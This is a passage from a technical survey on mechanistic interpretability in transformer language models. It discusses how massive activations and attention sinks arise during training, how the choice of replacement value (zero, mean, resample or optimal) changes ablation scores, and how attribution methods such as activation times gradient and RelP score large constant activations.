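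Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the gating experiment in their 7B setup. When each head had a gate that depended on the current token's vector, the sink ratio was 6.4% and the largest activation was 186. When the gate was the same for every input, the figures were 41.3% and 1,884. A gate therefore replaces the sink only if it can respond to the text. The gated models still have to turn heads off, but they do it in another way. "By-product" therefore describes the huge values better than it describes the function they help perform, which is turning heads off.

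### A small test of gates and attention residuals

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tried the same gate in models with about one million parameters. The models had to find a planted item in a sequence of random symbols and predict each next symbol. The gate cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, which is well within the variation between runs. Three ungated models that differed only in their random seed gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

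This doesn't contradict the larger experiment, because the gates had not learned to close. Their average value after 1,500 training steps was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model.

The team also tested attention residuals, which replace the running sum of the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier outputs. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one. In a model that mixed ordinary attention with layers that have a fixed-size memory, this change reduced the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the first token rose from 18.3% to 20.2%. Some of the reduction is arithmetic, since a sum can exceed its largest input but a weighted average can't. Neither version of this mixed model learned to find the planted item. All of these activations are below 100, so they are large only relative to the rest of a tiny model.

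The most striking result came from changing the training objective. When Rizwan and colleagues trained an ungated model only on its final answer, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9% and the largest activation from 74.9 to 26.2. Accuracy was 33.3% instead of 32.0%, both only slightly above the 25% a model would get by naming any of the planted items. Predicting at every position seems to create the pressure for a sink, since many positions have nothing useful to look up. Ordinary language models have to predict at every position, so this change of objective isn't available to them, but they can handle the pressure with something other than a huge activation.

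### How the values grow during training

If massive activations are by-products of training, we should be able to watch them form during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked how these activations developed in small models they trained and in the public training checkpoints of the Pythia model family.

The choice of dimension turned out to be a matter of chance. In their model with 51 million parameters, the largest activation was in dimension 207 with one random seed and in dimension 263 with another. Three runs of Pythia-410M had no dimension in common among their top three:

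- 357, 130 and 966 in the default run
- 110, 345 and 27 with a second seed
- 424, 584 and 216 with a third

In the default run, the dimensions that ended up largest were already in the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. As other large dimensions shrank, the share of the sink token's squared vector length that these dimensions accounted for rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

McClendon and colleagues explain the size of the values by a balance between growth and weight decay. Let m be the magnitude of the activation and w the weights that write into its dimension, with m roughly proportional to the length of w. At each step, the optimizer's update lengthens w and weight decay shortens it by a fraction proportional to a coefficient λ. Growth stops when the update's relative push equals λ. If the push itself weakens as 1/m, then relative to w it weakens as 1/m², and at the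 peak

c/m² = λ, so m = √(c/λ)

for some constant c. Cutting the decay coefficient to a quarter should therefore double the peak. The measured exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57, close to the −0.5 in the formula. This is less of a confirmation than it sounds, because the team chose the 1/m rule to match the measured exponent.

A more direct test started from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the typical activation at the sink token kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate, although the massive activation only levelled off. The formula doesn't cover the decline. At the usual weight-decay setting, the weights kept growing while the typical activation fell, and the team doesn't know why.

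None of this explains why training makes the values grow in the first place. McClendon and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen, Lin and Yao about the gradients that drive learning. A token that many later tokens attend to also receives gradients from all of them. RMSNorm divides this gradient, like the vector itself, by the vector's root mean square:

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ constant / RMS(x)

A very long vector therefore protects the sink token from an excessive gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this in their small model by removing large dimensions one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the protection came from the whole vector, not that dimension in particular. They could not repeat this comparison in fully trained Pythia models, where a few dimensions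 are far larger than the others.

On this account, a massive activation could be useful during training and have no use of its own afterwards. The finished model would still depend on it, because the later layers were trained with the value present. The optimizer also seems to play a part in concentrating the outliers in single coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers, which Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer.

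### Weakening the constant in a trained model

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on instructions. In the layer that creates the massive activation and every later layer, they took the first token's input to attention and set the dimensions with the largest RMSNorm gains to zero. The massive activation stayed in the residual stream, so the experiment changed only the input to attention.

Masking 10% of the dimensions raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%, and masking 70% left it at 64.6%, but masking all of them lowered it to 37.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the constant is useful but too rigid.

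In the small model that McClendon and colleagues studied, the eight largest dimensions had gains of about 0.65 to 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25. If Qwen3-4B has the same pattern, masking the dimensions with the largest gains first would not affect the massive activation until the mask covered nearly every dimension, so the milder masks may not have weakened the constant much. Shi and colleagues also report that masking the dimensions with the largest activations made results much worse.

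Fine-tuning the model with the full mask in place brought average accuracy back up to 62.2%. Most of the 26.5-point loss therefore came from removing something the existing weights relied on. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by contrast, applying the full mask without further training left the score about the same, at 20.9% compared with 20.3%, but the model scored only 14.6% when fine-tuned with the mask in place. A short period of fine-tuning can't show how well the model would have done if it had never had the constant.

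### A residual stream split in two

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) presents the main experimental challenge to the by-product view. The residual stream serves both as the network's working memory and as the source of its final output. Vemula reasoned that if massive activations are a way to handle these two functions together, they should disappear when each function has its own stream.

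In Vemula's design, every block can write to and erase from a working stream D. A second stream C only accumulates, and by the end of training the model reads its prediction from C alone. After each block,

C_new = C_old + c · P(D)

where c is a learned gate between 0 and 1 and P is a learned map that starts out as the identity. The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. The dimension ratio compares the largest dimension's average magnitude with the median dimension's. First-token concentration is the largest dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

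| Stream from which the model predicts | Dimension ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard residual stream, with QKNorm | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Stream C | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Stream C, with a penalty on writing to it often | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Stream C developed an outlier at the first token, and the penalty concentrated the outlier there even more. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs such a feature and will rebuild it in whichever stream it uses for prediction.

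The result is a problem for the double-role explanation, but it is weak evidence that every model needs massive activations. The outlier in C has the same index as the one in D, dimension 22, and C receives its contents from D through a map that starts as the identity, so the outlier may have been copied from D. The split model still normalizes the input to each block and uses softmax attention without a gate, so under the other by-product accounts, large values should form in D anyway.

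The comparison model is also unusual because its outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere (a first-token concentration of 1.01). It therefore had an outlier dimension, not the kind of massive activation that LLaMA2-7B has. The model with QKNorm had neither a high ratio nor a concentration at the first token, yet it did about as well as the others, with all the models' perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. Vemula acknowledges that the models are small and that each result comes from a single seed.

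### Computations that need a sink

A stronger argument for necessity is mathematical, though it concerns sinks, not massive activations. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a task in which one token in each sequence is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the BOS token, and at every other position it must output zero.

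Some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token, and a head in LLaMA2-7B that is active on code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

The proof for a single attention layer works by contradiction. The output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and V combines the value and output matrices. Suppose that at some position without a trigger, a substantial share of the weight falls on ordinary tokens. The output there must be close to zero, so V has to map those tokens to almost nothing. But the same V has to preserve their contents at the trigger, where the model must report their average. It can't do both. Almost all the weight at positions without a trigger must therefore go to the BOS token, which has no content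 to pass on. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves a weaker result, that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more such positions.

The argument depends on the attention weights summing to one. Ran-Milo also shows that attention with ReLU in place of softmax can solve the task with no weight on the BOS token, because all the weights can be zero at once. A gate on the output can have a similar effect, and Ran-Milo notes that models with gated attention don't develop sinks. The theorem therefore applies to ordinary softmax attention, not to language models in general.

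The proof doesn't imply that sinks need huge values either. Its models have no MLP blocks or RMSNorm, and a single coordinate equal to 1 identifies the BOS token, which is enough to create a sink. With RMSNorm, a massive activation is a convenient way to make a token's key constant, but the sandwich-normalized and DynamicTanh models do this in other ways.

### What one model needs and what any model needs

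Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B supports the claim that this model needs them, but not the claim that every good language model does. The 7B training runs are good evidence against that broader claim, at least as far as perplexity can show, though they don't establish whether LLaMA2-7B needs its own massive activations. Whether a model needs attention sinks depends on its architecture: one with ordinary softmax attention probably needs them for some computations, while one with gates can do the same computations without them.

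Circuit analysis concerns the first claim, because it takes the weights of one trained model as given and looks for the parts that produce an answer. If dimension 2533 scores high when LLaMA2-7B completes the sentence about Anna and Tom, the score isn't wrong just because another model could complete it without massive activations.

The by-product view limits what a researcher can conclude from that score about other models. With a different random seed, the same architecture and data would probably have put the large values in other dimensions, so the number 2533 has no meaning outside this set of weights. The dimension may also be in the circuit because of how the model normalizes its vectors rather than how it tracks names. Comparing circuits for the same task in two models trained alike, one with gated attention and one without, could help separate these possibilities. If the heads that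 track the names appear in both models and the large dimension appears in only one, the dimension is not a necessary part of how a model solves the task.

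## What an ablation puts in the component's place

An ablation score compares two runs of the model, and the second run depends on what the researcher writes in the component's place. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* and other works list several options, and none of them is an "off" setting. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value that would mean a component is absent. Let c be the component's value on the prompt, r the replacement, and m the measure of success when the component has a given value and everything else runs as usual. The score is

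effect(r) = m(c) − m(r)

If a component has almost the same value in every text, the choice of replacement value r can move that component from the top of an importance ranking to the bottom.

### One constant, four replacements

Take an idealized component whose value is exactly c on every input.

- Under zero ablation, the effect is m(c) − m(0), which can be as large as the model's whole performance on the task.
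- Under mean ablation, the average of many copies of c is c, so the effect is m(c) − m(c) = 0.
- Under resample ablation, the value on any other input is also c, so the effect is again 0.
- Under optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed, the replacement is whichever constant does the least damage. Putting c back does no damage at all, so the effect is 0.

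Suppose the logit difference on the sentence about Anna and Tom is 3. Zeroing the constant lowers it to 0 because the model stops producing sensible text, and zeroing a head that tracks the names lowers it to 1. The constant therefore scores 3 and the head scores 2. If we instead replace each component's value with its value from the counterfactual prompt, the head might score 2.5, while the constant scores 0.

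In real models, massive activations vary a little from prompt to prompt. If the value on a prompt differs from the average c by a small amount δ, the effect of mean ablation is roughly δ · m′(c), where m′(c) is the slope of the measure m at c. RMSNorm makes this slope tiny in LLaMA2-7B, where the two massive values rise and fall together, so mean ablation still gives a score near zero.

### What zeroing does to the other coordinates

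The RMSNorm example from LLaMA2-7B shows why r = 0 is such an unusual choice. The first token has values of 2,622 and −1,547 in two dimensions. The other 4,094 coordinates have a median of 0.2, but a few are larger. If their root mean square is 0.5, their combined length is about 32, compared with about 3,044 for the whole vector.

In the intact model, RMSNorm turns the two massive values into about 55 and −33, and a typical other coordinate into about 0.01. Zeroing the two massive values leaves a vector of length 32, which RMSNorm scales up to the usual 64. The typical coordinate then becomes 1, and all 4,094 remaining coordinates are about 95 times larger than in the intact model.

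The change in the next block's input is far from proportional to the reduction in the massive values. If both massive values shrink to a tenth of their size, the block still receives about 55 and −32, with the others at 0.1. At a hundredth of their size, it receives about 38 and −22, with the others at 0.7. Nearly all of the change therefore happens in the last tenth of the way to zero, and about half of it in the last hundredth, so setting the values to zero has a very different effect from most partial reductions.

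The ablation therefore does damage in two ways. It deprives the later layers of a constant key that attracts attention and a constant value vector that adds almost nothing. It also gives them a vector that never occurred at this position in training, in which the first word's remaining coordinates are now as large as those of any other token. Heads that still attend to the first token then copy some of this content into other tokens.

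Removing the spikes after normalization, when the other coordinates have already shrunk, could separate the effect of losing the constant from the effect of amplifying the other coordinates. Shi and colleagues came close to this with their full mask on Qwen3-4B, which set the first token's entire input to attention to zero and so amplified nothing. Accuracy still fell sharply, so losing the constant does serious harm by itself, at least in that model. How much the amplified coordinates add to the harm in LLaMA2-7B is unknown.

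### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson draw this distinction more generally. An ablation can worsen a model's performance through deletion, when later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. It can also do so through what they call spoofing, when the replacement makes later layers treat the input as a different one or clashes with the rest of the network's activations so that the computation breaks down.

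They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it would have on the other input, the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's information contributes to the classifier's performance.

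To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson choose the replacement

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the full model's prediction on input x, M(x, a) is the prediction with the component set to a, and L is the KL divergence between them. They prove that no other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss. Any such replacement amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution. Its expected loss is the average of the losses of those constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it.

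There is no formula for a*, the optimal value to put in the component's place, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. The mean would already be optimal if the output were a linear function of the component and the loss were squared distance. Neither condition holds in a transformer, where RMSNorm, for example, is nonlinear.

The table compares six replacements for the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The loss gap is the increase in the loss L caused by the ablation. The second column gives, for the median component, the optimal constant's loss gap as a share of that row's loss gap.

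| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value from the counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | – |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | – | 0.907 |

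Zero ablation gives the largest average gap and differs most from the counterfactual prompt in which components it identifies as important. For the median component, replacing zero with a better constant removes about 89% of the zero-ablation score, even though the new constant contains no more information about the input. Li and Janson attribute that excess to spoofing.

They acknowledge that a trained constant might help the model, not just avoid harming it, by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The score would then be too low. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since a network would be wasting capacity on dormant mechanisms.

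None of the scores in the table reflects the removal of GPT-2's massive activations, which occur only at the starting token. Li and Janson put the same padding token there in every prompt, and they never ablate anything at that position because its activations are the same for every input. They regard the token as a structural part of the architecture that heads attend to when no other token is relevant.

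### When zero and the mean agree

If μ is a component's mean, then zero ablation and mean ablation differ by

effect(0) − effect(μ) = m(μ) − m(0)

The difference vanishes when μ is close to zero, whatever the component does. Several results for ordinary components fit this rule.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered accuracy by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3 points, a difference well within the variation between samples. On an arithmetic test, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. This suggests that the choice between zeros and means matters little for attention heads, which attention sinks may partly explain. A head that usually attends to a token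 with a near-zero value vector usually outputs something near zero, so zero is close to its normal output.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammatical tasks in several models. The performance drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The paper reports that average activations are around 0.0001 or less in the models with very high correlations and often well away from zero in GPT-2. But it describes the replacement value as an average over all units in all layers. If that means every unit gets the same value, positive and negative activations cancel, and the average can be near zero even if some individual units have large constant values. We could then learn little about those units from the high correlations.

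The two methods can also disagree about an attention head. An amateur researcher's post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, examines a feature in Gemma-2-2B found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express a model's hidden state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, so the author drafted an explanation in which that head drives the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead increased the activity by 7%, and none of the heads tested reduced it under mean ablation.

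The author explains that the model never saw a head output exactly zero in training. But the head may never produce its mean value either, so using the mean doesn't guarantee a familiar input. The result comes from one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact sizes. It shows that the choice of replacement can create or remove an apparent link between two components, even when neither is a massive activation.

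### A counterfactual prompt with the same first token

Resample ablation usually gives massive activations at the first token a score of exactly zero, because the prompts usually begin with the same token. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or LLaMA2-7B, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on that token and is the same in every prompt that begins with it.

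If a is the activation on the original prompt and a′ the activation on the counterfactual prompt, then a′ = a and

effect(a′) = m(a) − m(a) = 0

apart from rounding errors. The result is the same for every task and every measure of success. It would be the same if the component were indispensable and if it were useless. Whenever a tokenizer inserts a BOS token, all prompts meet the condition automatically.

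The same reasoning applies to every token before the first difference between the prompts. "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" and its counterfactual are identical up to the comma, so their activations are too. In LLaMA2-7B, a second pair of massive activations at an early period token would also score zero if that token came before the changed name.

Without a BOS token, two prompts may begin with different words. Their massive activations then differ by a few percent, and normalization removes most of that difference, so the score is close to zero rather than exactly zero.

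A researcher who scores a whole residual dimension may not notice any of this. Resample ablation of dimension 2533 replaces its value at all tokens, but at the first token it replaces 2,622 with 2,622, so any score comes from the ordinary values at later tokens. A high score would be evidence about those values, not about the massive activation that dimension 2533 is best known for.

The identity also affects the usual test of a finished circuit, which replaces every activation outside the circuit with its counterfactual value. A massive activation outside the circuit keeps the same value, so it continues to do whatever it normally does. If the circuit then recovers most of the model's performance, that result depends partly on a constant that isn't in the circuit.

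### Averages over positions

Mean ablation preserves a constant only if the researcher averages over the right set of values. A massive activation is constant from one text to the next but varies greatly across the tokens of a single text, so averaging over both texts and positions mixes one huge value with many ordinary ones.

Suppose the prompts are 20 tokens long and only the first token has massive activations. The average in dimension 2533 is then 2622/20, or about 131, and the ablation writes 131 at all 20 positions. The table continues the RMSNorm example, with the ordinary tokens' values in the two special dimensions counted as zero in the averages. The last three columns show what the next block receives after normalization.

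| Token and replacement | Value in dimension 2533 | Dimension 2533 | Dimension 1415 | Typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, unchanged | 2,622 | 55 | −33 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary token, unchanged | about 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token, zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any token, pooled mean of 20-token prompts | 131 | 54 | −32 | 0.2 |
| Any token, pooled mean of 128-token prompts | 20 | 33 | −19 | 0.8 |
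| Any token, pooled mean of 4,096-token prompts | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 1 |

With short prompts, the ablation barely changes the first token, since 54 and −32 are almost its usual values, but it damages the other 19 tokens. Each of them gains the two spikes that normally mark a sink, and the coordinates that carry its own content shrink to a fifth of their size. The constant key that some heads attend to now appears at every token. With very long prompts, ordinary tokens are unaffected, but the first token loses its massive activations almost as completely as under zero ablation.

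A researcher could therefore report a large effect of "mean ablation" in both cases, but for different reasons, and both results would be consistent with the finding that massive activations are constants. The size of the measured effect would also depend on the length of the reference prompts, which is unrelated to the task.

Computing a separate average for each position solves the problem at the first token. Li and Janson do this up to the length of the shortest prompt. They pool the later positions, because only a few prompts are long enough to reach them and an average over one prompt would reveal which prompt it was.

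Position-specific averages can still fail for massive activations whose positions vary between prompts. In LLaMA2-7B, the second pair appears at the first period or newline. If one reference prompt in four has its first period at position 7, with a value of 802 in dimension 2533, the average at position 7 is about 200. An ordinary word at position 7 in the test prompt then receives 200 and starts to look like a sink. Owen and colleagues avoided this by locating each massive activation first and replacing only those values. Their method is safer, but the researcher has to use the prompt to decide where to put the replacement. By Li and Janson's definition, such an ablation is only partial, since it leaves the location of the constant intact.

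Using a single constant for all positions makes the same problem harder. Li and Janson do this in their circuit experiments so that the method can work on prompts with different structures. In dimension 2533, the first token needs a value in the thousands and the other tokens need a small one, so even the best constant would do damage. Li and Janson prevent this by not ablating the first position, but this means they never test it.

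Recent papers on attention heads differ in which positions they average over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages each head's activations over all positions in 96 prompts, and reports that its main ranking is stable under zero, mean, resample and random replacement. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) averages at one position near the end of control prompts that share no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. Averaging over all positions is probably less risky for head outputs, which seldom have one coordinate thousands of times larger than the rest. For residual dimensions, readers need to know which positions a paper averaged over to interpret its "mean ablation" score.

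### Clamping three dimensions in three models

A recent experiment shows how much the result can depend on the architecture. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Hengyu Li (2026) studied GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B. (Maximilian Li, who wrote the optimal ablation paper with Janson, is a different author.) In each model, Li clamped the three residual dimensions with the largest activations, setting each one to either zero or its median in that layer, at every token and after every layer. In Pythia-410M these were dimensions 130, 357 and 966, the same three that McClendon and colleagues found in the default training run.

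The table shows the average share of attention that goes to the BOS token and the cross-entropy loss on general text.

| Model | Attention to BOS, before and after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.7%, 55.0% | 3.8, 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0%, 71.3% | 3.4, 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5%, 4.9% | 3.2, 14.1 |

Clamping three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. All three models thus depend heavily on the dimensions with massive activations, but only Llama's attention sink disappears. Llama's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by assigning equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens.

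In Llama, the effect on attention was quite selective. The share of attention that tokens give to themselves fell only from 4.7% to 4.4%, and the share they give to the previous token fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. The attention that had gone to the BOS token spread thinly over the whole text. Li also measured how far repeated mixing by attention can amplify differences between tokens before they die out. This amplification rose from 1.41 to 7.44, which Li takes as evidence that the sink normally dampens such differences.

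In GPT-2 and Pythia, something other than a lost sink must cause the damage. The enlarged leftover coordinates may be responsible, because these models' LayerNorm also divides by a quantity that the large values dominate. Clamping may also remove useful information that the dimensions hold at ordinary tokens, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Li concludes that models with RMSNorm and full rotary position embeddings produce the sink through a narrow set of dimensions, while models with LayerNorm produce it in some other way. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in size, training data and the use of stored biases, and only one has both RMSNorm and full rotary position embeddings. Li tested them on eight sequences. The random dimensions used as a control matched the clamped ones in number but not in size, as in earlier experiments.

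Owen and colleagues found that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations barely changed its perplexity, whereas Li's losses correspond to an increase in perplexity from about 45 to about 4,000. Owen and colleagues replaced a few values once, at the layer where they first appear, while Li replaced three whole dimensions at every layer. GPT-2 can evidently still work after losing the massive values at one point, but not with those dimensions held fixed throughout. A claim about whether a model tolerates ablation of a dimension is therefore incomplete without specifying which values were replaced and at which layers.

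Li gives one set of figures for both replacements, although zero and the median can be very different. If a dimension is huge at one token out of 128 and ordinary at the rest, its median over tokens is an ordinary number, and both replacements remove the massive activation. If a dimension is large at most tokens, the median preserves its usual level and removes only the variation, much as a mean would. Separate figures for GPT-2 would help show whether its outlier dimensions matter because of their usual level or because of how they vary across tokens.

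### Choosing the question before the replacement

Researchers use zero ablation to find out whether a model needs a component at all. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, defends the method on these grounds. It tests how benchmark scores change when a head's whole contribution is removed, including the part that is the same for every input. In preliminary tests, the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zero is also practical because it requires no reference prompts and is the same for every task.

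The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this but still uses zero ablation for its main experiments. The objection is especially strong for a massive activation, because zeroing it also makes everything else in the vector 95 times larger. The score includes the effect of that change, so it overstates what the activation's constant value contributes. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large drop in its own results only as evidence of necessity under complete removal, and leaves open the size of a component's normal effect.

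Paired ablation takes the replacement from a counterfactual prompt, so it measures the effect of what differs between the two prompts. If they differ only in who handed over the keys, whatever the model does for both, such as recognizing English or expecting a name, cancels out. Caples and Neuhaus give a similar reason for using mean ablation. In a task about Python code, every example activates features that mean roughly "this is Python". Mean ablation leaves those features out of the circuit because they are the same in all the examples. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include them, along with everything else that is constant across tasks.

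This is an advantage for someone who wants to understand how a model chooses between "Anna" and "Tom". It is a drawback if the circuit is meant to explain the whole computation, because the model may be unable to do the task without the parts that cancelled out. Paired ablation also needs suitable pairs. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", where the extra word shifts all the later tokens by one position. Replacing activations position by position then swaps in the activations of a different word.

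Optimal ablation doesn't require pairs, but it can't determine whether a constant is important. Li and Janson ask how well the model could do "without" a component, meaning without any information from it about the input. A value of 2,622 that never changes carries no such information, so by their definition a researcher who leaves it unchanged has already removed the component. Sun and colleagues would call the same value indispensable. Both are right about LLaMA2-7B, and they disagree only about whether supplying a constant counts as doing something.

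Using two replacements on the same component is more informative than choosing between them. A component that scores high under zero ablation but near zero under a position-specific mean acts as a constant that the model relies on. If a component scores high under both, its variation matters, and a counterfactual prompt can then test whether that variation is related to the names.

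## How gradient-based attribution scores a large constant

With attribution scores, researchers don't have to run the model separately for every component. This can save a huge number of runs, because a large model has so many components. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Researchers still have to choose a replacement value, called the baseline in the attribution literature, and the choice affects constants much as it does in ablation. Using gradients adds another problem, because the slope at a massive activation is a very poor guide to what would happen if the value were removed.

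### The formulas

Let a be a component's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and m the measure of success. The scores below have the sign of an ablation effect, so a positive score means that the component helps. (The earlier formula for attribution patching has the opposite sign.)

| Method | Zero baseline | Counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | a · ∂m/∂a | (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a |
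| Integrated gradients | a · average slope between 0 and a | (a − a′) · average slope between a′ and a |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | a · ∂m̃/∂a | (a − a′) · ∂m̃/∂a |

Attribution patching with a zero baseline is better known as activation times gradient. In the last row, m̃ is the same measure of success, but its gradient treats parts of the model as constants.

Researchers differ over which prompt to use when computing the slope. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the counterfactual prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for its RelP scores, while Kramár and colleagues use the original. The choice doesn't affect the score of a component that has the same value on both prompts.

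Integrated gradients have several versions too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the version in the table, which moves the activation itself from the baseline to its actual value. Others move the model's input from one prompt to the other and record how the activation responds. These versions also score massive activations at a shared first token as zero.

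### A constant in a linear model

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in a model with no normalization or attention:

y = w·x + b·c

Here x depends on the input and c is constant. Let w = 2, b = 0.01 and c = 500, so c always adds 5 to y. If x is 1 on the prompt and −1 on the counterfactual, y is 7 on the prompt and 3 on the counterfactual.

With a zero baseline, x scores 2 and c scores 5. With a counterfactual baseline, x scores 4 and c scores 0. All three methods give these scores because the slope is the same everywhere and there is nothing for RelP to simplify. Both sets of scores are correct, since the constant contributes 5 of the output's 7 but nothing to the difference between 7 and 3.

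Averaging over a dataset can widen the gap between c and x. If x is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, its zero-baseline scores of 2 and −2 cancel, while c scores 5 every time. Kramár and colleagues prevent this cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging, which would give x an average of 2, still less than c's 5.

In Nanda's example from GPT-2 small, a bias term raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt, in a task where the total logit difference is about 3. The bias helps when the answer is "John" and hurts when it is "Mary", so its effect cancels out if each name is the answer equally often. But zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruins the prediction whichever name is correct, so that effect has the same sign on every prompt and wouldn't cancel out.

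### A slope that is almost flat

Normalization fixes a vector's length, so stretching the whole vector doesn't change what the next block receives. As Nanda works out, normalization has zero slope along the vector's own direction, while a small change at right angles to it passes through as if the normalization were linear.

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching gave good estimates for attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad ones for the first MLP and the residual stream. Nanda calls these "big" activations because they make up much of the vector that the normalization rescales. Nanda had expected nearly perfect estimates for the residual stream close to the final layer, since little computation remains there, but the normalization made them inaccurate.

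A massive activation is about as big in this sense as a component can be. At the first token in the LLaMA2-7B example, the values 2,622 and −1,547 have a combined length of 3,044, while all the other coordinates together have a length of about 32. Suppose we multiply the two massive values by α and leave the rest alone. After RMSNorm, the pair has length

64 · 3044α / √((3044α)² + 32²)

At α = 1 this is almost exactly 64, but its slope is only about 64 · (32/3044)², or 0.007. Activation times gradient therefore assigns the pair 0.007 out of 64, about one part in 9,000.

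Scoring the two coordinates separately gives a different picture. Let p and q be the rates at which the measure of success changes with the normalized values in dimensions 2533 and 1415. Changing 2,622 alone alters its ratio to −1,547, which does affect the next block. The resulting scores are

- 14.2p + 24.1q for dimension 2533
- −14.2p − 24.1q for dimension 1415

With p = 0.1 and q = −0.1, these are about −1 and 1. Each dimension could rank high by absolute value even though the pair as a unit scores nearly zero.

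The same cancellation happens in any vector that a block reads through RMSNorm. Activation times gradient, summed over all the vector's coordinates, is zero apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε in the denominator, so the total credit that reached the normalized vector is lost at this step.

### Freezing the denominator

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe this kind of loss as "relevance collapse". Their remedy comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the components that produced it. RelP runs the model normally, then computes the gradient with four changes:

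- In RMSNorm, it treats the denominator as a constant.
- In SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), it treats the second factor as a constant.
- In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants.
- Where a gated MLP multiplies two sums, it halves the gradient.

The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, each factor times its gradient is 6, for a total of 12. Halving gives each factor 3, so the total equals the neuron's output of 6.

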